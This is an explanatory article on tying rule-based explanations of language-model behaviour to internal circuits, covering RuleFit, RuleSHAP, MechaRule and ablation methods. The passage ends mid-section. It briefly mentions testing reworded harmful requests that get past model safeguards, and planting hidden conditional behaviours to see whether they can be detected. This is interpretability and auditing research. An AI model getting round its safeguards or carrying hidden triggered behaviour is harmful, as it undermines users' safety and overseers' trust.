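# Linking rule-based explanations of language model decisions to internal circuits: what grounded rule extraction can and cannot establish

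## What it means to tie a rule to a model's internals

Rule extraction means restating what a trained neural network does as if-then rules that a person can read and check. In grounded rule extraction, a recent extension to large language models, researchers also look for the parts of the network that each rule depends on, usually by disabling parts and recording which answers change.

Suppose a model completes the prompt "147 + 30 =" with 177, and someone who has run thousands of such prompts notices that the model gets the sum right when the second operand ends in 0 but gets many other sums wrong. The condition in this rule, that the second operand ends in 0, is a predicate, meaning a yes-or-no property of an input or output, and the conclusion is that the model gets the sum right. A rule like this, fitted only to inputs and outputs, is a surrogate rule.

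The rule summarises the answers but may not explain them, because models that work quite differently would fit it. One model might add column by column and tend to drop the carry out of the units column. It would get sums right when the second operand ends in 0, because those sums never produce that carry. Another model might have memorised many sums with round numbers and have no reliable method for the rest. Both would answer "147 + 30 =" correctly, but on "147 + 31 =", which also involves no carry, the first should succeed and the second may well fail. More prompts of this sort would separate these two candidates, but other candidates would remain, and no list of prompts and answers shows which part of the model to alter to get different answers.

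Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A description that only restates the phenomenon does none of this, however accurate it is. The paper gives the example of GPT-3, which did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether the reader can track another person's false belief, but much worse after small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact. "GPT-3 passes false-belief tests" accurately summarised the first results but was a poor guide to how the model got them.

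Millière and Buckner propose intervening on the model's internals. On the account of causation they adopt, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Observing the internals isn't enough to establish this. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

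### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers or single digits) and turns each token into a vector. That vector enters the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe as a shared memory running from input to output. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The model then converts the stream's final state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the layers' outputs are summed, a researcher can examine what one component added to the stream and what happens when that contribution is removed.

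Two kinds of component do the work. Attention heads move information between token positions. In "147 + 30 =" the model has to produce its answer at the equals sign, so something must carry information about 147, the plus sign and 30 to that position. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) transform the information at each position. An MLP layer contains thousands of hidden units, or neurons. Neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n$, a number that depends on the current state of the stream, and an output vector $v_n$ that training has fixed. The layer adds to the stream the sum

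$$m = \sum_n a_n v_n .$$

The vector $m$ has as many coordinates as the stream. Its $j$-th coordinate, $m_j = \sum_n a_n v_{n,j}$, is called a write coordinate and is the number that the layer adds to slot $j$. Neurons and write coordinates are easy to confuse, especially because some papers call both of them neurons, but a result about one is not a result about the other. Setting $a_n$ to zero removes one neuron's contribution, which can reach every slot, and leaves the rest of the sum alone. Fixing $m_j$ overrides the number added to a single slot, to which every neuron in the layer may have contributed.

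Neither unit has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to re-express the activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Each direction in the set is an SAE feature, and it is often easier to interpret than a neuron.

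A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) adds that the subset should be minimal, and cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the term. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or an average over many prompts, or with a value taken from another prompt. The model then continues running as usual, and the researcher compares its answers with those it gave before the replacement.

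### Four claims

Someone who reports having tied the rule about second operands to a model's internals could mean any of four things, each a stronger claim about the inside of the model than the one before.

1. The prediction claim: the rule predicts the model's outputs. On new prompts, sums whose second operand ends in 0 come out right and the others fail more often. Behaviour alone can establish this.
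2. The necessity claim: the behaviour fails without a particular component. Ablate one write coordinate and correct sums turn wrong. This involves no rule, and the component might matter for every sum, or for producing any sensible text at all.
3. The anchoring claim: the rule predicts on which inputs the behaviour fails without the component. Ablation spoils "147 + 30 =" and "212 + 60 =" and leaves "147 + 36 =" as it was. A rule that does this is an anchored rule.
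4. The computation claim: the component computes the condition in the rule. Its activation registers whether the second operand ends in 0, and later layers use it as that information.

A later claim in this order does not always require the earlier ones. A rule can predict outputs perfectly even if nobody has identified a component that matters, and a component can be necessary without any readable rule describing when. The anchoring claim does presuppose necessity, at least on the inputs where ablation impairs the model. But its rule predicts what an ablation will change, while the rule in the prediction claim predicts when the model will succeed, and the two rules can have different conditions even in the same model.

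The step from anchoring to computation is the one most likely to mislead. Suppose the model only just gets sums with round numbers right, with the correct answer barely ahead of its nearest competitor. Almost any disturbance will then make it get them wrong. Ablating a component could spoil exactly the sums whose second operand ends in 0, and the anchored rule would be true even though the component had nothing to do with detecting zeros. Conversely, a component may compute the condition without the rule being anchored to it, because a second component does the same job and ablating either one alone changes nothing.

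### Black-box and white-box extraction

Work on much smaller networks had already split along similar lines. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on the subject, the earliest method dating from 1988. Most surveys of the field sort methods by how closely they examine the network's internals, a criterion from the taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and describe its outputs in terms of its inputs. Decompositional methods look for conditions sufficient to activate each hidden and output unit, write these as rules, and combine them into rules that run from input to output. Eclectic methods, a hybrid class, examine the units but produce input-to-output rules directly.

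Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an early black-box method that takes the pedagogical approach. TREPAN sends inputs to a network, many of them generated for the purpose, and grows a small decision tree that imitates the network's classifications. In four domains, ranging from votes in Congress to DNA sequences, the tree agreed with the network on between 85.7% and 95.9% of test examples. This agreement is the tree's fidelity, while its accuracy is its agreement with the true labels. On one of the DNA tasks, recognising promoters, the tree's accuracy was 87.6%, slightly higher than its fidelity of 85.7%. Fidelity matters more for rule extraction because the extracted rules are meant to describe the network. The rule about second operands predicts whether a model will answer correctly, so its fidelity is the share of prompts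 on which that prediction matches what the model does.

High fidelity supports only the prediction claim. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, a 2026 workshop paper on medical classifiers, warn that rules taken from a surrogate tree do not exactly represent the network it imitates. In one experiment, they removed rules one at a time from a set that classified breast tumours, and the loss of a single rule cut the set's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36. They were ablating the surrogate, though the result could easily be mistaken for evidence about the original network. The network kept all its weights and would have classified tumours exactly as before.

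Decompositional methods are meant to support the computation claim, since they derive each rule from the unit that is supposed to carry it out. They don't transfer easily to language models. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most extraction methods suit shallow networks, and that decompositional ones assume hidden units take discrete values, in effect on or off. Neurons in a transformer have graded activations and, because of superposition, respond to mixtures of features. Rules written unit by unit and chained through dozens of layers would probably be unreadable even if they were correct.

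### MechaRule and the case for narrow rules

MechaRule ties rules about a language model's behavior to individual coordinates inside the model. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) presented it at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026, in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. They ran it on three open-weight models with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, GPT-J-6B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct). The two main tasks are arithmetic with the four basic operations on whole numbers up to 299, and harmful requests in altered wording. In the second task, "success" means that the model produced a harmful completion, so its safeguards failed. The method has four stages: behavioral rule extraction, search space reduction, causal localization and neuron-anchored rules. The first stage fits surrogate rules that separate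 successes from failures. The second selects a compact set of test inputs and a shortlist of write coordinates. The third ablates those coordinates in smaller and smaller groups until it finds single coordinates whose ablation changes many outcomes. The last fits a new rule for each of these coordinates to predict on which inputs its ablation changes the outcome.

The first stage yields evidence for the prediction claim, the third for necessity and the fourth for anchoring. MechaRule does not establish the computation claim. Sovrano and colleagues describe their main guarantee as necessity under ablation and disclaim sufficiency, uniqueness and minimality. They treat an anchored rule as evidence for a readable trigger, not as proof that the underlying mechanism works by that rule. Their "neurons" are write coordinates throughout, so an anchored rule is tied to a coordinate of an MLP layer's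 output, not to a hidden unit.

A narrow, readable rule is likely to correspond to one number inside a model only if the model divides its work into narrow parts. If a model added by a single general procedure, disabling part of that procedure might well spoil sums of every kind, not just those that meet a condition like "ends in 0". Nikankin and colleagues argue that models instead do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a limited numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. A more recent paper, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), gives the same account and cites earlier findings that ablating such neurons severely damages arithmetic while leaving many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

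MechaRule builds on this view. Sovrano and colleagues reason that if a rule correctly names the trigger of one heuristic, a small set of components should matter a good deal on the inputs the rule covers and much less on others. This hypothesis needs testing, and the bag of heuristics doesn't straightforwardly support it. If many small contributions combine to produce the right answer, removing one will often leave the answer unchanged, and a real heuristic will then fail the necessity test.

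*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) interprets the same neurons differently, proposing that they may be fragments of circuits that handle a sum digit by digit. A neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 might be detecting a units digit of 4 or 9, and one that responds to results between 200 and 290 might be detecting a digit in a higher place. The evidence so far is a small exploratory analysis, and the paper calls its results preliminary. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read a whole number as one token, and they acknowledge that models that read each digit separately might lead to different conclusions.

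The disagreement is concrete for the rule about second operands, because "ends in 0" describes a units digit. A component that detects this could be a standalone heuristic for round numbers or one of ten digit detectors in a systematic procedure for addition. Ablating it might spoil the same sums in both cases. The anchored rule would then be equally true of both models, and only evidence about what the component computes and how later layers use it could distinguish them.

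## Extracting rules from behaviour alone

Researchers have to notice that round numbers matter before they can look inside a model for whatever responds to them. MechaRule's first stage finds such patterns using only prompts, answers and a record of which answers were right.

For arithmetic, Sovrano and colleagues enumerated every pair of operands from 0 to 299 for addition, subtraction and multiplication (90,000 prompts per operation), and every pair from 1 to 299 for division. Each record holds the prompt, the model's output, any fields a program can parse from them (such as the operands and the operator) and a label for success or failure. If a model answers "147 + 36 =" with 173, it has probably dropped a carry, while an answer of 9 suggests a different kind of error, but both are labelled as failures. Rules fitted to these labels therefore describe when the model succeeds, not which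 answer it gives.

### Building a predicate vocabulary

A rule-fitting algorithm needs columns of yes-or-no values, not strings of text, so the next step is to choose the predicates that produce those values. Sovrano and colleagues start with a few hand-written ones, such as the operator and the range in which an operand falls. They then show a language model batches of successes and failures and ask it to propose further predicates that might separate the two, such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result in [175,200]". They discard proposals that are ambiguous, impossible to compute or already in the list, so that each one they accept is a deterministic test that a program can run on a record.

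The language model only suggests predicates, and Sovrano and colleagues decide which to keep by computing three scores for each one against the success labels. The first is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The second measures how far the predicate improves on the base rate of success when used to pick out successes. The third is the gap between the predicate's average values on successes and failures, in standard deviations. They can then remove weak predicates, extreme outliers and near-duplicates, which correlate closely with a predicate already present.

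### RuleFit: from trees to weighted rules

Trying every combination of predicates is feasible only for small vocabularies. RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*) avoids this search by taking its rules from decision trees, which existing algorithms can fit quickly.

The method begins with boosting, which fits many small trees in sequence, each one largely to what the earlier trees left unexplained. Suppose one tree first splits sums by whether the second operand ends in 0, then splits those that don't by whether the first operand is below 20. Every node below the root gives a rule, which joins the conditions on the path to that node with AND. This tree has three end points and gives four rules, among them "second operand ends in 0" and "second operand does not end in 0 AND first operand is below 20". A tree with $t$ end points gives $2(t-1)$ rules, none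 with more than $t-1$ conditions. Friedman and Popescu draw the tree sizes at random, mostly small, so that a few longer rules are available in case shorter ones don't fit the data well.

Hundreds of trees give far too many rules to read. RuleFit treats each rule $r_k$ as a new variable, equal to 1 when the rule covers an input and 0 otherwise, and fits a weighted sum of these variables to the outcomes $y_i$:

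$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_K}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\Big(y_i,\ a_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k r_k(x_i)\Big)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}|a_k| .$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the lasso penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. With a large enough $\lambda$, many weights become exactly zero and their rules drop out. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) favours few non-zero weights because a long list of rules tends to overfit the sample and people can't interpret it.

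### RuleSHAP: a penalty that depends on the features

RuleFit can miss conditions that matter mainly in combination. Its decision trees add one split at a time, so if two properties affect the outcome only when both are present, neither may look useful alone. Sovrano (2026), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, proposes RuleSHAP, which estimates how much each feature matters before building any rules and favours the important ones from then on.

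The estimate uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value for one input is its average contribution to the prediction across all possible subsets of the other features. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, so SHAP, the standard software method, approximates it.

1. For each feature, RuleSHAP takes the mean of its absolute Shapley values over all inputs and adds their standard deviation. It rescales the totals to sum to one, which gives every feature $i$ a weight $\bar\rho_i$.
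2. It fits boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program, and has it consider roughly one feature at each level of a tree. Features with a larger $\bar\rho_i$ are more likely to come up.
3. It reads the rules off the branches and gives each rule $r_j$ the average weight of the features it mentions, $\rho_{r_j}$. It then fits the rule weights $w$ with a modified lasso,

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac12\lVert v-Xw\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_{j}\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_{r_j}+\epsilon},$$

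where $v$ holds the outcomes, $X$ records which rules cover which inputs, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

4. It ranks the surviving rules by $|w_j|$.

Suppose one rule mentions two features with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and another mentions a single feature with a weight of 0.03. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the modification multiplies the first rule's penalty by about 3.3 and the second's by about 33, so the second rule has to improve the predictions much more to be kept. This helps if the Shapley values identify the right features. If they identify the wrong ones, the penalty falls more heavily on the right rules, and Sovrano accepts that the theoretical case for the method then fails.

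The ranking also differs from RuleFit's, which multiplies a rule's weight by $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the share of inputs the rule covers. That factor is 0.5 for a rule covering half the inputs but about 0.1 for one covering 1%. Sovrano omits this factor because a real trigger may affect only a small part of the data.

MechaRule first runs RuleSHAP without the lasso, because at this stage Sovrano and colleagues would rather have too many candidates than lose a good one. They run RuleSHAP again later, on the outcomes of ablations. The first run produces a ranked list of clauses, each a set of conditions joined by AND, and they still have to choose which clauses to combine.

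### Scoring a rule and joining clauses

They score clauses with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Take the clause "second operand ends in 0" and an invented sample of 1,000 sums in which every second operand is below 100 and round numbers are deliberately over-represented:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Second operand ends in 0 | 240 | 60 |
| Second operand ends in another digit | 160 | 540 |

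The clause predicts success in the top row and failure in the bottom one. It is correct 780 times, so its accuracy is 78%, which is less impressive than it sounds because predicting failure every time would already give 60%. The MCC uses all four cells. Here there are 240 true positives, 60 false positives, 160 false negatives and 540 true negatives. To calculate the MCC, one multiplies the two counts of correct predictions, subtracts the product of the two counts of wrong ones, and divides by the square root of the product of the table's two row totals and two column totals:

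$$\frac{240\cdot540-60\cdot160}{\sqrt{300\cdot700\cdot400\cdot600}}\approx0.53 .$$

A perfect rule has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a rule unrelated to the outcome has an MCC of 0. The difference between MCC and accuracy matters most when one outcome is rare. GPT-J solves only about 2% of MechaRule's arithmetic prompts, so a rule that predicted failure for every prompt would be about 98% accurate, but its MCC would be 0 by the usual convention.

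Sovrano and colleagues start from highly ranked clauses and add others with OR, keeping an addition only if it raises the combined rule's MCC. Suppose the clause "both operands below 20" covers 70 further sums in the sample, 60 of which the model gets right. The combined rule now has 300 true positives and 70 false positives, and its MCC rises to 0.64, so the clause stays. A clause that covered 80 further sums, only 20 of which the model gets right, would lower the MCC to 0.45, so they would reject it. Because the procedure is greedy, it can miss a better combination whose clauses don't raise the MCC when added one at a time.

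### When two rules fit equally well

In this sample, the rules "second operand ends in 0" and "second operand contains a 0" cover the same 300 sums, because any number below 100 that contains a 0 also ends in 0. They therefore produce the same table and the same MCC. But the first rule suggests that the model's behaviour depends on the position of the 0, and the second that its presence is enough.

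Only the second rule covers "147 + 104 =", so testing more sums with operands like 104 would show which rule predicts better. More data would not help with a third rule, "the correct result ends in the same digit as the first operand". For addition, this is true exactly when the second operand ends in 0, as in 147 + 30 = 177, so no sum can separate the third rule from the first. Yet a model that checks the last digit of the second operand is doing something different from a model that compares the result with the first operand.

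Rule-extraction software often settles ties like these for convenience. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019), a tutorial on a package called pre, explains that the package keeps only one rule from any perfectly correlated set by default, and that this does not affect predictive performance. This is sensible if the aim is prediction, but it means that the software's tie-breaking may determine which rule a reader sees. MechaRule's removal of near-duplicate predicates carries the same risk. Someone who plans to look for a component that responds to the surviving predicate would benefit from keeping a list of the ones it displaced.

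### Recovering rules that a researcher planted

Researchers usually can't check whether a surrogate rule contains the right condition, because they don't know what that condition is. Sovrano therefore tested RuleSHAP by planting conditions. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B. Each model explained between 4,179 topics (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 topics (Llama-3.1 8B) related to climate action, health and gender equality.

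Before the test, each model rated every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven features, including how common, positive, controversial or interdisciplinary it is. When a topic's ratings met the planted condition, a program outside the model added a style instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a request. Sovrano measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of the resulting explanations, with three ratings by a language model as supplementary evidence.

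There were three sets of instructions of increasing complexity. Pairing each condition with each output measure it should affect gave 14 targets per model. The scores in the table are MRR@1, averaged over the five models. MRR@1 here is the share of targets whose top-ranked rule exactly matches the planted one.

| Planted conditions | Targets | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property: commonality of 4 or less gives one sentence, otherwise several paragraphs | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
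| Two properties together: commonality of 2 or less and positivity of 3 or more give several paragraphs; positivity of 4 or more adds negative framing | 5 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| The same, plus convoluted language when interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

RuleSHAP ranked the planted rule first for 40 of the 70 combinations of model and target (a score of 0.571), and RuleFit did so for 22 (0.314). Plain decision trees never recovered a planted rule exactly. RuleSHAP scored highest on GPT-4o (0.79) and lowest on GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.36). Most of the misses had the right output measure or direction but a wrong predicate or threshold.

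Sovrano also measured how well the extracted rules picked out the topics that had received the planted instruction, whether or not the wording matched. The median MCC of the top-ranked rule was almost the same for both methods, at 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. So RuleSHAP was much better at naming the condition but hardly any better at predicting when it held. This is the problem of the tied rules appearing in real data, and it suggests that a respectable MCC is rather weak evidence that a rule has the right predicates.

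Both methods had the correct predicates available from the start, because the eleven properties included commonality, positivity and interdisciplinarity. In this respect, the test was easier than studying an ordinary model, where researchers cannot be sure that their candidate properties include the correct ones.

The planted conditions were also never inside the language model. The outside program compared the scores with the thresholds, and the model received only the resulting instruction to write at length or to sound negative. A rule that recovers the condition perfectly correctly describes the behaviour of the combined system, but there is no reason to expect a component inside the model that checks whether commonality is 2 or less. The experiment supports using RuleSHAP to find conditions on behaviour, and was not designed to test claims about mechanisms. Sovrano recommends treating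 extracted rules as hypotheses for an audit and checking them with targeted tests.

The scores also do not carry over directly to MechaRule. Sovrano removed parts of RuleSHAP one at a time and found that choosing features by their Shapley weights mattered most. The score on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.50 to 0.07 without this step, and to 0.29 without the reweighted penalty. MechaRule keeps the Shapley-based selection, but it drops the lasso altogether, uses yes-or-no predicates instead of graded scores, and joins clauses with OR. Sovrano did not test that combination on planted rules.

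### Vocabulary, fidelity and hidden differences

These methods can only find rules that their vocabulary of predicates can express. If a model fails whenever a sum carries out of the units column, and no predicate tests for carrying, the trees can only approximate the pattern with digit and range predicates. The resulting rule might predict quite well but use a dozen clauses to describe a failure with a simple cause. A rule's complexity therefore depends partly on the vocabulary. "Interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5" is awkward to build from thresholds, but it would be a single condition if the list included "the score is odd". A language model can propose more predicates, though presumably these will tend towards ideas that people have already written about. The model being explained might depend on regularities in how its tokens are encoded that neither a person nor a language model would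 propose.

Even with a rich vocabulary, there is still a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) extracted rules from BERT, an older language model that they used to classify texts. They selected the words that seemed to influence BERT most, recorded which of them each text contained, and fitted a decision tree to BERT's classifications. On a set of YouTube comments, some of them spam, the rules agreed with BERT 88% of the time when they selected 50 words and 94% when they selected 150, but the number of clauses rose from 32 to 57 and their average length from about seven conditions to more than nine.

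BERT sorted tweets about the 2016 US presidential election by moral content, and some of the programs extracted for this task had more than 400 clauses with about 20 conditions each. Agiollo and colleagues could keep programs shorter by limiting the depth of the tree, but this made high fidelity harder to reach. Even the short programs are harder to read than their length suggests, because the clauses apply in sequence. In the 32-clause program for YouTube comments, the last clause labels a comment as spam only if none of the previous 31 has labelled it, so readers can't understand that clause on its own.

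RuleSHAP has a similar difficulty. It produced 2,316 rules for GPT-4o across all the output measures and planted conditions. The leading rules can be clear. For explanation length under the most complex instructions, the top rule was exactly the planted one, with an importance score of about 2,006, compared with 111 for the next rule. But the top few rules describe the model only partially, and reading all 2,316 may not help someone understand it much better.

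Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity would not show which mechanism a network uses. For example, a small network might have one hidden unit that detects when the second operand ends in 0 and sends a signal to the output. A second network might have two copies of that detector, with its output depending on the larger of their signals. The two networks agree on every possible input, so any surrogate fits both equally well. But disabling one detector in each changes the first network's answers and leaves the second's unchanged. The effect of an ablation therefore has to be determined by performing it.

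### The case for surrogates

Many questions about a model can be answered without knowing its mechanism. A company that wants to know when its customer-service model gives long or slanted answers can use a rule that predicts them. Such a rule may be its only option, since the weights of models such as GPT-4o are not public. RuleSHAP needs only the model's responses, so Sovrano could apply the same procedure to GPT-4o and to Llama models whose weights anyone can download.

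Surrogate rules are also easy to test on new inputs. In a further experiment without planted instructions, Sovrano extracted rules from Llama-3.1 8B's ordinary behaviour and checked them on topics that weren't used to fit them. On average, the effects had the predicted direction for 97% of those topics. One rule picked out 173 conceptually dense, uncommon and negative topics on which the model's explanations tended to be subjective. Adding an instruction to write neutrally on only those topics lowered the average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. The rule helped identify where to add the instruction, but the drop doesn't confirm that density or negativity had caused the subjective tone, because the instruction would probably work on other topics too.

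MechaRule places a similar requirement on its surrogate rules. It turns the best clauses, five per model for arithmetic, into splitter rules, which divide the prompts into those a clause covers and those it doesn't. A clause has to separate prompts that depend on some component from prompts that don't, but it need not describe how the model works. "Contains a 0" might separate them nearly as well as "ends in 0", even if only one of the two matches anything the model computes.

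## Choosing an intervention and measuring its effect

Once a splitter rule has divided the prompts, researchers disable part of the model and compare how many outcomes change in each group. They first have to choose which part to disable, at which tokens to disable it, what value to substitute for its normal activation, and what counts as a changed outcome. Each choice affects what the experiment measures, and sometimes changes the result a great deal.

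### What to disable

Attention heads and MLP neurons are distinct units in a transformer's architecture. Each head computes its output separately from the others, and each hidden neuron in an MLP layer has a nonlinear function applied to it alone, so mixing a layer's neurons together before that step would change what the layer computes. Individual neurons can also have large effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four language models judge factual statements true or false. Replacing the activation of one neuron in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or of two neurons in each of the other models, with its value on the opposite statement removed between 52.7% and 56.6% of each model's preference for the right verdict.

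Nothing in the architecture singles out a write coordinate in the same way. Suppose that the residual stream has only two slots and that an MLP layer adds the vector (5, 0). A later layer reads the stream with weights (2, 1), which gives 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 10. Now rotate the whole space, so that the vector becomes (3, 4) and the weights become (0.4, 2.2). The later layer still gets 0.4 × 3 + 2.2 × 4 = 10. In general, if $R$ is a rotation, $m$ the vector and $W$ the matrix of reading weights,

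$$(WR^{\top})(Rm)=Wm ,$$

so the rotated model gives the same output as the original on every prompt. But setting the first write coordinate to zero takes the result from 10 to 0 in the original model and from 10 to 8.8 in the rotated one. Real transformers also rescale each slot by a learned factor before a layer reads the stream. This doesn't rescue the coordinates, because one can move those factors into the reading weights and then rotate as before.

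A statement such as "this coordinate matters for round numbers" can therefore be true of one model and false of another that behaves identically. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) describe changing one coordinate as a special case of changing a subspace, where the subspace lines up with an axis. Sovrano and colleagues accept that their "neurons" depend on the chosen basis and note that MechaRule could be run on hidden neurons or attention heads instead.

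There are still practical reasons to try write coordinates. There are fewer of them to test, since an MLP layer usually has several times as many hidden neurons. Training also distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions more than the architecture does, because the usual optimisers set the step size separately for each weight. This may make some coordinates distinctive. The results suggest some specialisation too. In Qwen2-7B, MechaRule found 135 influential coordinates for arithmetic and 120 for harmful requests, and only nine were on both lists. One might expect more overlap if each coordinate were an arbitrary mixture of everything the model does.

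An SAE feature avoids the arbitrary axes because training fits its direction to the model's activations, but it depends on the particular autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems. One feature may split into several in a larger autoencoder, a general feature may fail to activate on inputs where a more specific one activates instead, and retraining from a different random start may produce different features. A rule anchored to an SAE feature could therefore partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

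### What counts as a change

MechaRule records only whether each input flips, meaning that ablation turns a correct answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a correct one. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't count. This test uses the finished answer, so it works for answers of any length, whereas a shift in the logit of the correct answer is easiest to interpret when that answer is a single token.

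The disadvantage of counting flips is that sums the model only just gets right flip more easily. An ablation that reduces the correct answer's lead by 0.3 logits flips a sum with a lead of 0.2 but not one with a lead of 5, even though it has the same effect on both. Ahmad and colleagues instead measure the margin, which is the average logit of tokens for the right verdict minus the average logit of tokens for the wrong one. This detects effects too small to flip an answer, but researchers have to choose the competing tokens beforehand, and a large change in the margin may still leave the answer the same.

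For flips, the definitions are as follows. Let $b$ be the outcome before ablation, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. MechaRule treats the two cases separately, so that all the flips in one analysis go in the same direction. Among the inputs with outcome $b$, let $D^+$ be those that the splitter rule covers and $D^-$ the rest. If $B_A(x)$ is the outcome on input $x$ after ablating the set of coordinates $A$, the two flip rates are

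$$\delta_+(A)=\Pr_{x\in D^+}[B_A(x)\neq b],\qquad \delta_-(A)=\Pr_{x\in D^-}[B_A(x)\neq b].$$

Strength is the larger of the two rates, and selectivity is the difference between them:

$$E(A)=\max\{\delta_+(A),\,\delta_-(A)\},\qquad S(A)=\delta_+(A)-\delta_-(A).$$

A single coordinate $j$ is an agonist if $E(\{j\})\ge\tau$, and it is selective for the covered inputs if $S(\{j\})\ge\varepsilon$. Sovrano and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.2. Their main text reverses the selectivity inequality, but the appendix gives it correctly.

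Take two invented coordinates, each tested on 64 covered and 64 uncovered inputs:

| | Covered inputs flipped | Uncovered inputs flipped | Strength | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 40 (0.625) | 6 (0.094) | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| Second coordinate | 62 (0.969) | 64 (1.000) | 1.000 | -0.031 |

Both coordinates are agonists, but only the first is selective. The second is stronger, but whether the rule covers an input hardly helps predict whether ablation will flip the model's decision on it. The ablation may also be damaging the model in general. MechaRule would list both, because it searches by strength and records selectivity afterwards.

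Flip rates measured on at most 64 inputs per group are uncertain, so Sovrano and colleagues keep a coordinate if the upper confidence limit on its strength is at least 0.2. Some coordinates on MechaRule's list therefore have a measured strength below 0.2. One of them flipped only 2% of covered inputs and 11% of uncovered ones. In a group of 64 inputs, about seven flips are enough for a coordinate to be kept. This criterion makes the search less likely to miss a real agonist, but the reported agonist counts will include some coordinates whose true strength is below the threshold.

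### What to put in its place

An ablated component still needs an output value, because later layers use it as input. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. If a coordinate normally stays between 8 and 10, zero is an extreme value for it.

Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over a set of reference prompts, and positional-mean ablation uses a separate average for each token position. Resample ablation copies the value from another input. In counterfactual ablation, that input is chosen to change the property under study while keeping most of the prompt the same. For example, "147 + 30 =" can be paired with "147 + 31 =".

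Mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve what the prompts have in common, while zero ablation removes both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm was known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. This connection appears unnecessary under resample ablation, which preserves that information, but essential under zero ablation, which removes it. Even when the program is known, one has to specify the ablation to say which connections belong to the circuit.

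The mix of reference prompts can also determine which inputs flip. For example, a coordinate might equal 2 when the second operand ends in 0 and -1 otherwise. If a tenth of the reference prompts have round second operands, the mean is -0.7. Replacing the coordinate with this mean shifts it by 2.7 on round numbers and by only 0.3 on the others, so the ablation will probably look selective for round numbers. If half the reference prompts have round second operands, the mean is 0.5 and the shift is 1.5 in both groups. The coordinate distinguishes round numbers equally well in both experiments, so the measured selectivity may differ only because the first ablation disturbs round numbers more than the others.

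#### An optimised constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the replacement that lets the model perform as well as it can without the component. They say a replacement can do harm either by deleting information that the model was using or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For instance, a value copied from a run on "212 + 65 =" may make later layers treat the current sum as 212 + 65, or may conflict with other components' information about the current operands.

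To keep spoofing as low as possible, Li and Janson use the constant $a^*$ that minimises the expected loss $\mathcal L$ between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's:

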